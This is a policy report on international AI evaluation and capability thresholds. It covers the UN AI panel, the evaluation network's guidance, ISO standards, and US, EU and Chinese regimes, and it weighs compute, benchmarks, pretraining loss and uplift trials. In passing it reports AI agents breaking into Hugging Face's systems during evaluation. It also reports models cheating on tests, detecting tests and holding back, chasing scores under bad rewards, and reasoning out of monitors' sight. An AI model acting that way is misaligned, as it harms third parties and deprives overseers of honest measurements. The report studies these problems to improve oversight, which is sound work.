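Kenya is the only African member of the evaluation network. Other members could not easily have done its work in Kiswahili, but its role is still like that of a Codex member that sends delegates and some data while another country runs the study and writes the report. Most other African countries have no part in the network, so they can't comment on a method before the members publish it.

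The United Nations has created two bodies with much wider membership. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts from all regions, who serve as individuals. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel first met on 3 March. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

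The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July that covered seven areas, from AI science and the economy to human rights and security, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September it published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports the brief's conclusion that stopping this incident did not show that people could reliably control more capable agents.

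The panel helps with the shortage of experts from poorer countries, because scientists from every region now assess the evidence together. It doesn't solve the shortage of data, because it reviews existing research, and most research on frontier models comes from a few companies and institutes in rich countries and China. Its mandate also prevents it from prescribing policy, so it could not set a capability threshold.

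Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), he describes a tension in the panel's design between governments' need for assessments that take account of political realities and scientists' need for freedom from political influence. The panel would lose scientific credibility if governments treated its 40 places as national seats, but many countries would have little reason to trust its findings if governments ignored geography. JECFA faces the same problem on a smaller scale, as when it reviewed Chinese data without a Chinese member.

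The other UN body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum rather than a group of experts. According to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), governments, technology companies, academics and civil society were due to take part in its first meeting, a two-day event opening in Geneva on 6 July 2026. The Dialogue is open to every UN member, unlike the evaluation network. But a country can do little more than state its position in two days, and the Dialogue has no committees to turn countries' positions into draft standards.

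The choice of test languages also shows who is represented. Of the ten languages in the network's joint test of safeguards, only Kiswahili is native to Africa. The test did not include Hausa, Amharic or Yoruba, each of which has tens of millions of speakers. A test of safeguards needs many languages because if a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Hausa, anyone with a translation tool can exploit the gap. Language coverage matters less in a test of whether a model can help make a virus, which can reasonably use the language in which the model performs best, because a determined user can translate the answers.

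Local evaluators are also likely to find harms that a translated test would miss. A fraud script that works in Nairobi might imitate a mobile payment service that few evaluators in Washington or London have used. Kenya could write a test for this kind of fraud and ask other members to run it, which would reverse the usual roles.

### Whether wider participation slows the work

One objection to including more countries is that larger groups take longer to agree, and AI moves too fast for that. For example, the ISO 26000 working group aimed to finish in 2008 but took about two years longer. More members also means more translation, more comments to answer and more delegates who need the technical background explained. Large meetings also take skilled evaluators away from testing models.

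For decades, Codex has faced demands to work faster and to include developing countries more fully. An independent evaluation in 2002 recommended both, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Members show support for Codex* (2003). These goals conflict if every country has to meet in person, but much less if a small group that includes a poorer country writes the draft and many countries comment on it in writing. Online meetings also help. When the labelling committee met online in 2021, participation rose by about half in most categories, according to Boatwright and colleagues. Meeting online saves airfare, but a country still needs someone who has read the draft and can attend at night if the meeting is in another time zone.

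Excluding countries can also postpone delays rather than prevent them. Fast-tracking Microsoft's document format led four developing countries to appeal, and more than 50 governments recorded objections to the aflatoxin limits for food aid. Neither case proves that earlier consultation would have produced agreement, but a committee can change a draft more easily than a finished standard.

The UN panel's record suggests that a geographically broad group of experts can work quickly. The panel produced its preliminary report within four months of its first meeting, and its brief on the Hugging Face incident weeks after the summer in which the incident occurred. But its members did not have to negotiate a rule on behalf of their governments, which is usually what takes time. The panel's record is therefore much more relevant to assessing evidence about AI than to agreeing on a threshold.

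For AI testing, the case for a small group is strongest where the material is dangerous. There is no need for 100 governments to see the questions in a test on growing a virus, for example. Those governments could still help decide which harms to test for, how evaluators should report their uncertainty and what must happen when a model crosses a threshold. A developing country could co-chair that work with full authority, as Brazil did at ISO.

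A developing country would also need a paid team at home. A fund could, for example, give an evaluation institute in Kenya or Senegal enough money for five specialists and computing time for several years. The institute could begin by repeating larger institutes' published tests of downloadable models. Its staff could then challenge a method from experience. The fund should not rely on donors, because the Codex Trust Fund ran short of money just as some of the countries it supported were learning to lead.

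## What governments have already agreed on AI evaluation

Ten governments, working through the evaluation network, have already agreed on much of how to run a basic AI test, so a new evaluation institute in Kenya or Senegal would not have to invent its methods. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members, although *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI website, lists India among 11 jurisdictions with a safety institute or something similar.

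The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. Its members have refocused on the science of measurement, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which coordinates the network in 2026. This probably made it easier for the United States to stay, since it had already renamed its own safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

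The American government, however, does not present the network as neutral. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists "counter authoritarian influence" as one aim of American participation and says that CAISI will keep advocating for US interests. It also says that the network's consensus reflects much of CAISI's own work, including a draft guide to running benchmarks. A Chinese official could fairly conclude that the Americans drafted the consensus and their partners approved it. But most of the advice is ordinary good practice that a Chinese laboratory could follow without making a political concession.

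### Eight points of agreement and five open questions

Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published eight points of consensus in February 2026. Three concern planning. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they write or run it. They should then choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and adjust prompts and settings to match. They should also consider other languages and cultures, because a model's safeguards may work differently in them.

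Evaluators should check their work even when money is short, for example by reading transcripts of what the model did. They should also report uncertainty and make tests resemble real use closely enough for the results to apply outside the laboratory.

The remaining three are about reporting. Evaluators should disclose enough for others to repeat the work, describe each test separately along with the elicitation it involved, and state the main findings in terms a policymaker can understand.

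None of this is controversial. For example, the network could agree that evaluators should measure either best or ordinary performance and say which, because both are legitimate things to measure. Governments that wanted a capability threshold would all have to choose the same one. Best performance is the better choice for dangerous abilities, because a determined attacker will try more than the default settings.

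The members left five questions open:

- whether evaluators should work from a risk model, meaning an explicit account of how the ability they measure could lead to harm
- what to prioritise when time, staff and money are limited
- what to publish and what to withhold
- how flexible a standard report template should be
- how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and filters, rather than the model alone

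Three institutes have since published papers on these questions. Canada's paper on disclosure and Singapore's on testing systems are both relevant to joint testing. The French institute wrote about priorities. According to the summary in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it advises evaluators to ask first who will use the result and what finding would change that person's decision, then to begin with light tests and go deeper only if those reveal something.

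The question about risk models matters most for thresholds. A score of 60 percent on a virology test is a reason for concern only if somebody has explained how a model with that score would help a person make a virus, and which obstacles would remain. Some evaluators already work this way. Others pointed out in San Diego that plenty of useful tests, such as public benchmarks, don't measure risk, but nobody could defend a threshold based on such a test.

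### The guidance of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first detailed guidance, *Best Practice*, in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. *Best Practice* describes the steps, in order, for third-party evaluators who run existing tests and use software to grade the answers.

They begin by defining the ability they want to measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions, and explaining why the test captures it. Next they survey the available benchmarks. A benchmark is useless for comparing leading models if they all score near the top. Its results are also suspect if developers may have trained their models on the questions, so the network recommends keeping questions or answers private where possible.

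The advice on comparability is that evaluators should always grade different models' answers in the same way, but don't always have to use the same prompts. A prompt that suits one model may confuse another, and a low score would then be weak evidence of what the second model could do. If the aim is to find each model's best performance, evaluators may need a different prompt for each.

During elicitation, an evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts until the score rises may end up with prompts that suit only those questions. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends dividing the questions into separate sets, so that evaluators explore with two to five questions, tune their prompts on 70 to 80 percent of the total, and calculate the final score from the 20 to 30 percent they have not looked at.

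This protection has a cost. Suppose an evaluator divides the invented virology test of 200 questions into 5 for exploration, 145 for tuning and 50 for the final score, and the model gets half of the 50 right. The approximate 95 percent margins are:

- With 50 questions: 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) = 14 percentage points
- With all 200: 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) = 7 percentage points

A measured score of 50 percent would be consistent with a true score anywhere from 36 to 64 percent, so the test could not show whether the model was above or below a 50 percent threshold. The network notes that its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more. A test meant to enforce a threshold would need several hundred questions in the final set alone, and experts in culturing viruses would have to write them.

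Evaluators should also record every setting that could change the result. These include how long the model may reason, how many attempts it gets, whether its safeguards are on, and which company hosts it, because hosts sometimes run the same model in a weaker form. They should keep the full logs, label each version of the test, and try a small run before paying for a large one. If another AI model grades the answers, people should check a sample of its grades.

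The last step is debugging, which covers more than broken code. Models sometimes cheat by searching for answers online or finding a solution file left in the test environment. They may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. A model may detect a test without mentioning it, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to tell. This could be a serious problem for a threshold, since a model that detected a test and held back would look safer than it was.

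The network advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large gaps, which is a sensible way to catch a badly hosted model. This check would also need to change if high scores brought new duties, because developers would then have a reason to publish low scores, and a match with those scores would prove much less.

### What the guidance leaves out

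The guidance covers only a small part of AI evaluation. The summary by Australia's industry department, Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), lists the exclusions plainly. Most of them are kinds of evidence that a regulator would want before restricting a model:

| Left out | What it would tell a regulator |
|---|---|
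| Agentic tests | Whether a model can carry out a long task with tools, such as breaking into a network |
| Human-uplift studies | Whether people with the model do better than people with only an internet search |
| Expert assessment | Whether specialists judge the model's work to be of professional quality |
| Red-team tests | Whether an attacker can get past the safeguards |
| Propensity tests | How likely the model is to behave in a harmful way |
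| Open-world evaluations | How the model performs on real tasks outside a fixed test |
| Building new tests | How to replace a test that has become too easy or has leaked |
| Interpreting results | What a given score means |

Uplift studies come closest to measuring what a biological threshold is concerned with, which is how much a model would help a novice. Scores on written questions are a less reliable measure, since a model with a high score could be little help to a novice who can't handle the equipment, and one with a modest score could help a great deal by answering the one question on which the novice was stuck. For cyberattacks, a multiple-choice test is a poor substitute for watching an agent attempt the attack.

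The most important omission is how to interpret the results. Two institutes could follow every step, get the same score and still have no common view of whether that score indicated danger. In Codex terms, the network has standardised part of the laboratory method but has no equivalent of the acceptable daily intake.

It made sense for the network to start with automated tests, which are cheap and which new evaluators will probably run first. Agentic tests come next on its programme, and much of the existing advice also applies to them. Within a year or two, members can probably agree on how to run these tests. Agreeing on how to interpret the results will take longer because it involves deciding how much risk to accept.

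### Testing standards at ISO

China takes part in SC 42, the AI committee that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission. The American National Standards Institute provides the committee's secretariat. China hosted the first meeting in Beijing in April 2018, when the chair was a senior director at Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. A Chinese expert has also led the committee's working group on computational methods.

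The committee has 45 participating countries and 25 observers. If all 45 voted on a draft, it would need 30 of their votes to pass. China and the United States would each have one vote.

SC 42 is producing a series of standards on testing, ISO/IEC 42119. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks and contributes to the drafting, reported after a committee meeting in Sydney that two parts had reached the publication stage. Part 2 describes testing techniques for use throughout an AI system's life. Part 3 covers verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it suits its purpose). The committee was still drafting part 8, on what makes a good benchmark and how to assess generative AI, including with red-team tests. The two finished parts cite MLCommons' benchmarks as examples, so the consortium has an interest in presenting those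 parts as important. Parts 2 and 3 give countries a shared vocabulary and procedure for testing, but they don't set a score at which a developer must act.

In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi argue that ISO shouldn't try to go much further. They interviewed 50 people involved in AI standards, inside and outside the traditional bodies. Interviewees respected ISO's procedures but described four problems. Companies had little reason to adopt most AI standards. Technical committees were badly equipped to settle questions of value. Smaller firms, civil society and poorer countries struggled to take part. And a standard that takes 18 to 36 months to develop arrives too late to guide the testing of new models.

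The interviews also suggest that wider participation has drawbacks. One expert estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Others said that people who could attend only some meetings reopened points the group had nearly settled, which slowed everyone down. Some large technology companies placed experts on several national committees at once, which gave them influence over several countries' votes, while frontier developers such as OpenAI were largely absent.

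Roberts and Ziosi conclude that ISO should standardise "trailing-edge" matters, such as how a company manages well-understood risks. Safety institutes and industry groups, which can move faster, would write the detailed specifications for "leading-edge" work such as testing new models. ISO's standards could then refer to those specifications.

The evidence comes mainly from one subject, bias in language models, which is harder to standardise than many capability tests. One interviewee pointed out that a fairness rule used in the United States would be illegal to apply in Britain. It is much simpler to determine whether an agent broke into a test computer. But deciding how many successful break-ins are too many requires a value judgement, so the argument still applies to thresholds.

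The larger difficulty with their proposal is political, because it would leave the details of each test to smaller groups. If the evaluation network wrote them, China could vote on ISO's general standard but would have no say in the specifications that set out the tests themselves. ISO would need to let members outside the network propose and review specifications too, even if that slowed the process somewhat.

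### How companies set their own thresholds

Since governments have not agreed on capability thresholds, the best-known public ones come from developers. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for managing risk. The companies' frameworks were more specific about what to do. Meta, for example, linked its thresholds to decisions to release a model, withhold it or stop developing it. The ISO standards, which committees wrote before general-purpose models became common, contain nothing as specific.

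The companies were much weaker at explaining why they set each threshold where they did. Most described a catastrophe in words, such as a model giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. They rarely estimated how likely the catastrophe was at a given level of ability, or how many people it would harm. Anthropic gave one of the clearer explanations, saying it had loosely modelled its levels on the American rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Companies also used different numbers of levels, and nobody could tell whether "high" for cyberattacks meant the same degree of risk as "high" for biology.

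Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with aircraft design, where the accepted rate of catastrophic failure is below one per billion flight hours:

1,000,000,000 hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year = about 114,155 years of continuous flying

AI developers have no accident record to derive such a figure from, so an equally precise threshold would mostly be guesswork. They could still publish their reasoning, including the harm they have in mind, the steps the model would make easier and how unsure they are. Governments could then compare those arguments even without comparable numbers.

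### The American, European and Chinese systems

The United States has set up a government process to identify models that cross a threshold, but has kept the threshold secret. In the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), issued on 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

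The White House declared the resulting framework final on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the framework five weeks later (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) or by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*). Conner also found it unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain and the United States might no longer be able to test an unreleased American model side by side, as they did in 2024.

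The government could publish what "covered" means without revealing the test questions, which it has good reason to keep secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes giving the assessments to federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money. That would improve the decisions, but foreign governments still couldn't check them, whereas in the ractopamine dispute EFSA could at least recalculate JECFA's figures.

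*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. Groups from both left and right have called for the rules to be published.

Critics also doubt that the system is voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only". Events in June support this view. Graylin and Rosenwasser recount that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, because of a possible way around their cyber safeguards. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The order was an export control, not part of the testing framework, but a developer deciding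 whether to cooperate would surely have it in mind. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that the order and the classified threshold move decisions about access out of open politics.

According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a separate accord between Trump and AI company heads on 29 September includes independent audits, and Trump plans a ten-person oversight board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms for the companies as "police yourselves".

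The European Union has published far more of its system. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, so 27 countries share a compute threshold. Developers of models above it must assess and reduce serious risks, and can follow the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply. Under the Code, their evaluations must have internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. These requirements closely match the network's consensus. But the Code lets each developer define its own risk levels, which it must justify to the European Commission, so two companies can follow the Code with different capability thresholds.

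China's compulsory tests mainly assess the content of a model's answers rather than its dangerous abilities. Before offering a generative AI service to the public, a company generally has to assess the service's security and register with the internet regulator. The national standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and an acceptable response in at least 90 percent of sampled answers. Unacceptable answers include political content that the state forbids, discrimination and commercial violations.

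Chinese work on those abilities is newer and mostly voluntary. In September 2025, a national standards committee revised an official AI safety framework that covers loss of control and help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a more detailed framework in July 2025. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks that developers should not accept. The laboratory tested a range of recent models and reported that none had crossed a red line, though it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line in biology. The China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign safety institutes, links existing universities and laboratories and is not a regulator.

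### A common method without a common threshold

Suppose an American company trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and evaluators in Washington, Brussels and Shanghai, all following the network's guidance, find that it beats practising virologists on the same test. This result would not make it a covered frontier model under the American order, because the order concerns cyber abilities. In the EU, the developer would already have duties because of the computing power it used, and the developer's own framework would determine whether the score required stronger safeguards. In China, the result might cross a line in the Shanghai framework, but the compulsory tests would still depend mainly on whether the model's answers were acceptable.

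The governments would differ even though nobody disputed the score, because they base duties on different things: a secret level of hacking ability, an amount of computing power and the content of answers. More work on prompts, logs and margins of error would not bring them closer to agreement.

China and the United States have also agreed on less than the network's eight points, since China had no part in writing them. The two have worked together on ISO's more general testing standards. The network could take its guidance to SC 42 and invite Chinese evaluators to revise it before a vote. The advice on dividing test questions and keeping logs would be a good place to start because it reveals nothing about either country's models.

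## Choosing a measure for a shared AI capability threshold

Washington, Brussels and Shanghai could accept the same test score and still disagree about a model, because each attaches duties to something different. A shared threshold needs a quantity that all of them measure the same way. The main candidates are training compute, benchmark scores, pretraining loss, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, and expert judgement. Ideally, the measure would track danger closely, be possible for outsiders to check, be hard for developers to fake, and still be meaningful a year later.

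### Training compute

Compute is the easiest quantity to count. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations used in training by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and by the number of tokens of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer knows the figure roughly before training begins, and an auditor can check it against chip records and electricity bills without handling dangerous test questions.

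The EU presumes that an AI model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The report covers an article of 4 December 2026 in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including models that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many took far fewer.

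Some of the most capable models in the world therefore fall below the American line. A law that regulates developers might still cover Anthropic if one larger model crossed the line, but duties that attach to each model would not apply to its models below the line. The EU's line is ten times lower, so these models are more likely to exceed it, though a model that took 8 × 10²⁴ operations would fall below both. The European Commission can designate a model below the EU's line and can also change the line.

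Kaplan says better algorithms now contribute more to ability than extra compute does. If, to take an illustrative rate, the operations needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations would take only 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. At the illustrative rate, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would make up for about two years of progress. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

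Counting one training run also leaves out the compute used for experiments and for generating training data. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider a limit on all the compute a company spends on improving its models. They want a definition that companies can't escape by relabelling their work, and note that the simplest would count everything a company does. Any narrower definition would require an auditor to judge the purpose of many computing jobs. Compute is more useful for deciding which models to test than for deciding which are dangerous.

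### Benchmark scores and indices

A benchmark measures ability more directly, and anyone with access to the model can rerun a public one. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them with standardised protocols. But *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) notes that the Act gives little guidance on what those protocols should contain, and that details as small as the spacing in a prompt can change a score considerably.

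Benchmarks used to remain useful for years, but the strongest models can now outgrow one within months. El Filali and Bedar report a view among benchmark designers that a test is already dead if the best model scores 80 percent when the test comes out. That standard makes sense for tracking progress, but a test for a single threshold only has to separate models near that threshold, so it doesn't matter if later models all score 99 percent. It does matter when an evaluator has to show that a strong model is still below a higher threshold. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability without harder tasks.

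An index can outlast any one benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out a way to estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark on one scale, without assuming any link between ability and compute. The calculation uses an S-shaped curve:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

With a slope of 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. A model two units above it should score 88 percent, and one four units above it 98 percent. Going from four units to six adds less than two points, so harder benchmarks are needed to separate the best models. Designers can add new benchmarks as old ones become too easy, provided some models are tested on both.

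The research group Epoch AI publishes an index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of 154.0 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the threshold were 155, nobody could say with confidence whether the model had crossed it. Because the index combines many subjects, a model could also score higher by improving at mathematics without becoming more useful to someone making a virus.

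METR measures a model by how long a human programmer would need for the software tasks it can complete, which is easier for a legislator to grasp. Understanding AI puts this time at 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, a 45-fold increase. A threshold in hours or days would be easy to understand, but evaluators have to find out how long people take, which is slow for tasks that last a week. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

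Outsiders often depend on the developer even for benchmark results. METR's (2026) assessment of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had ten working days of access to run a few tests of its own.

### Pretraining loss

Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They later use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and behaving as they want. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text at the end of pretraining. In its basic form, it is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 25 percent has a loss of 1.39. Perplexity expresses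 the same result as e raised to the power of the loss, so these two models have perplexities of 2 and 4.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's loss figures back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Loss sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark. A developer can also measure it before the riskier reinforcement learning begins, which may give warning of abilities that tests haven't yet detected.

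Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

One is that loss does not register what reinforcement learning adds. 机器之心 and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, report the figures Kaplan uses. The index scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

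| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text and in different units, so loss can only be compared between models from the same company. A limit that barred OpenAI from building models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss can indicate the least a model is able to do, but not the most.

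Another drawback of loss is that a developer could make it look worse with little or no harm to the finished product, by changing how it ends pretraining or by using a training objective other than predicting the next token. To lower an index score, the developer would have to sell a worse model or misreport the results, and an auditor has a better chance of catching that. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A very capable model that never used the letter Z would assign zero probability to any token containing it, and its loss would be infinite because −ln(0) is infinite. An auditor would notice that, but could have trouble deciding whether a new way of dividing text into tokens was a trick or a real improvement.

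Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one can teach a model to chase scores. In the company's automated audits, four models that entered reinforcement learning together scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, and the models with stronger pretraining did better. Kaplan admits this evidence is thin. It covers four models from one company, and the best-scoring model, Fable 5.2, was also the most likely to recognise a test. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down where a monitor could read it.

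The first drawback, which Pachocki had named himself, is enough to rule out loss as the only limit. He had also named the difficulty of comparing companies, the weak link between loss and any particular danger, and uncertainty about how low loss can go, and he wanted other measurements alongside it. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index score after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how far AI is speeding up AI research. The two men disagree more about which measurement should trigger the limit than about what to measure. Kaplan's choice doesn't obviously favour his employer, since Anthropic's best released model scored 179.4 on its index in November and OpenAI's scored 176.4. But Anthropic had tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at public ones, so part of the gap may come from the difference in settings.

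Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a loss limit, as long as a reasonable third party applied it. They think such a party could fairly easily assemble a common set of text for all developers. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit held. A company that later broke the limit, or a thief who stole the unused algorithms, could make very fast progress.

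### Trials with people

An uplift study is the most direct way to find out whether a model helps people do harm. It compares novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so they would use harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills.

Such trials need many volunteers. In an invented study with 40 novices in each group, 12 succeed with the model (30 percent) and 6 without it (15 percent):

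- Difference: 30 − 15 = 15 percentage points
- 95 percent margin: 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 40) = 18 points

The true effect could be anywhere between slightly negative and 33 points. With 400 people in each group, the margin of error would fall to about 6 points, but few institutes could recruit and supervise 800 novices in a laboratory, and the developer might replace the model before the study finished.

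Another government could check the result only by reading the records closely or repeating the trial with new people. A developer that wanted a low result could give the volunteers little training in using the model. If the comparison group may use older AI models that anyone can download, measured uplift will shrink as those models improve, even though novices as a whole are becoming more capable. A threshold would therefore have to name a fixed baseline, such as what novices could do with an internet search and no AI.

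Asking people how much a model helps them is much cheaper than running an uplift study, but much less reliable. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Uplift studies are too slow to run on every new model, but a few good ones could show how much a model with a given score on a faster test helps real people, which benchmarks alone don't measure.

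### A score of 46 percent

Whichever test governments choose, some models will land close to the line. Imagine a threshold of 50 percent on a test of 200 tasks, and a model that completes 92 of them, or 46 percent:

- Standard error: √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 200) = 3.5 percentage points
- 95 percent margin: 1.96 × 3.5 = 6.9 points
- Interval: about 39 to 53 percent

The result doesn't show whether the model's true success rate on tasks like these is above or below 50 percent. What happens next depends on who bears the uncertainty:

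| Rule | Tasks completed before duties apply | A model that completes 92 |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator must show that the model is above the line | 114 or more | No duties |
| The measured score decides | 100 or more | No duties |
| The developer must show that the model is below the line | 87 or more | Duties apply |

For any result from 87 to 113, the outcome can depend more on who bears the burden of proof than on the model. If the regulator has to prove that the model is above the threshold, the developer benefits from a short, noisy test with a wide interval, but a longer test is worth paying for if the developer has to prove that the model is below it. With about 600 tasks and the same 46 percent, the whole interval would fall just below 50 percent and the developer would have no new duties. JECFA similarly puts the burden on the manufacturer when it refuses to recommend a residue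 limit without enough data.

Better elicitation could change the outcome. Suppose a second team gives the same model better tools and more attempts, and the model completes 116 tasks, or 58 percent. The new interval runs from about 51 to 65 percent, so duties apply under all three rules. The first interval covered only chance in the choice of tasks, so it did not account for differences in elicitation.

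Evaluators could allow for the gap in advance. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. A regulator could similarly use past models to estimate how much extra effort usually adds to a score. If the usual gain were 12 points, as in this example, a threshold of 50 percent under full elicitation would become 38 percent for a quick first test. A model that scored above 38 percent would go to a team with more time. The regulator would need to update this margin regularly, since a new tool can make the next gain much larger than the last.

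### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Some thresholds concern effects that no single test can capture, so experts have to judge the evidence as a whole. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The fear is that models will help build their successors so effectively that AI capabilities grow faster than people can test and control them.

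Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026 covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report called the risk from automated research low, but the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic was less confident of this than before because the best task-based tests had saturated. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling.

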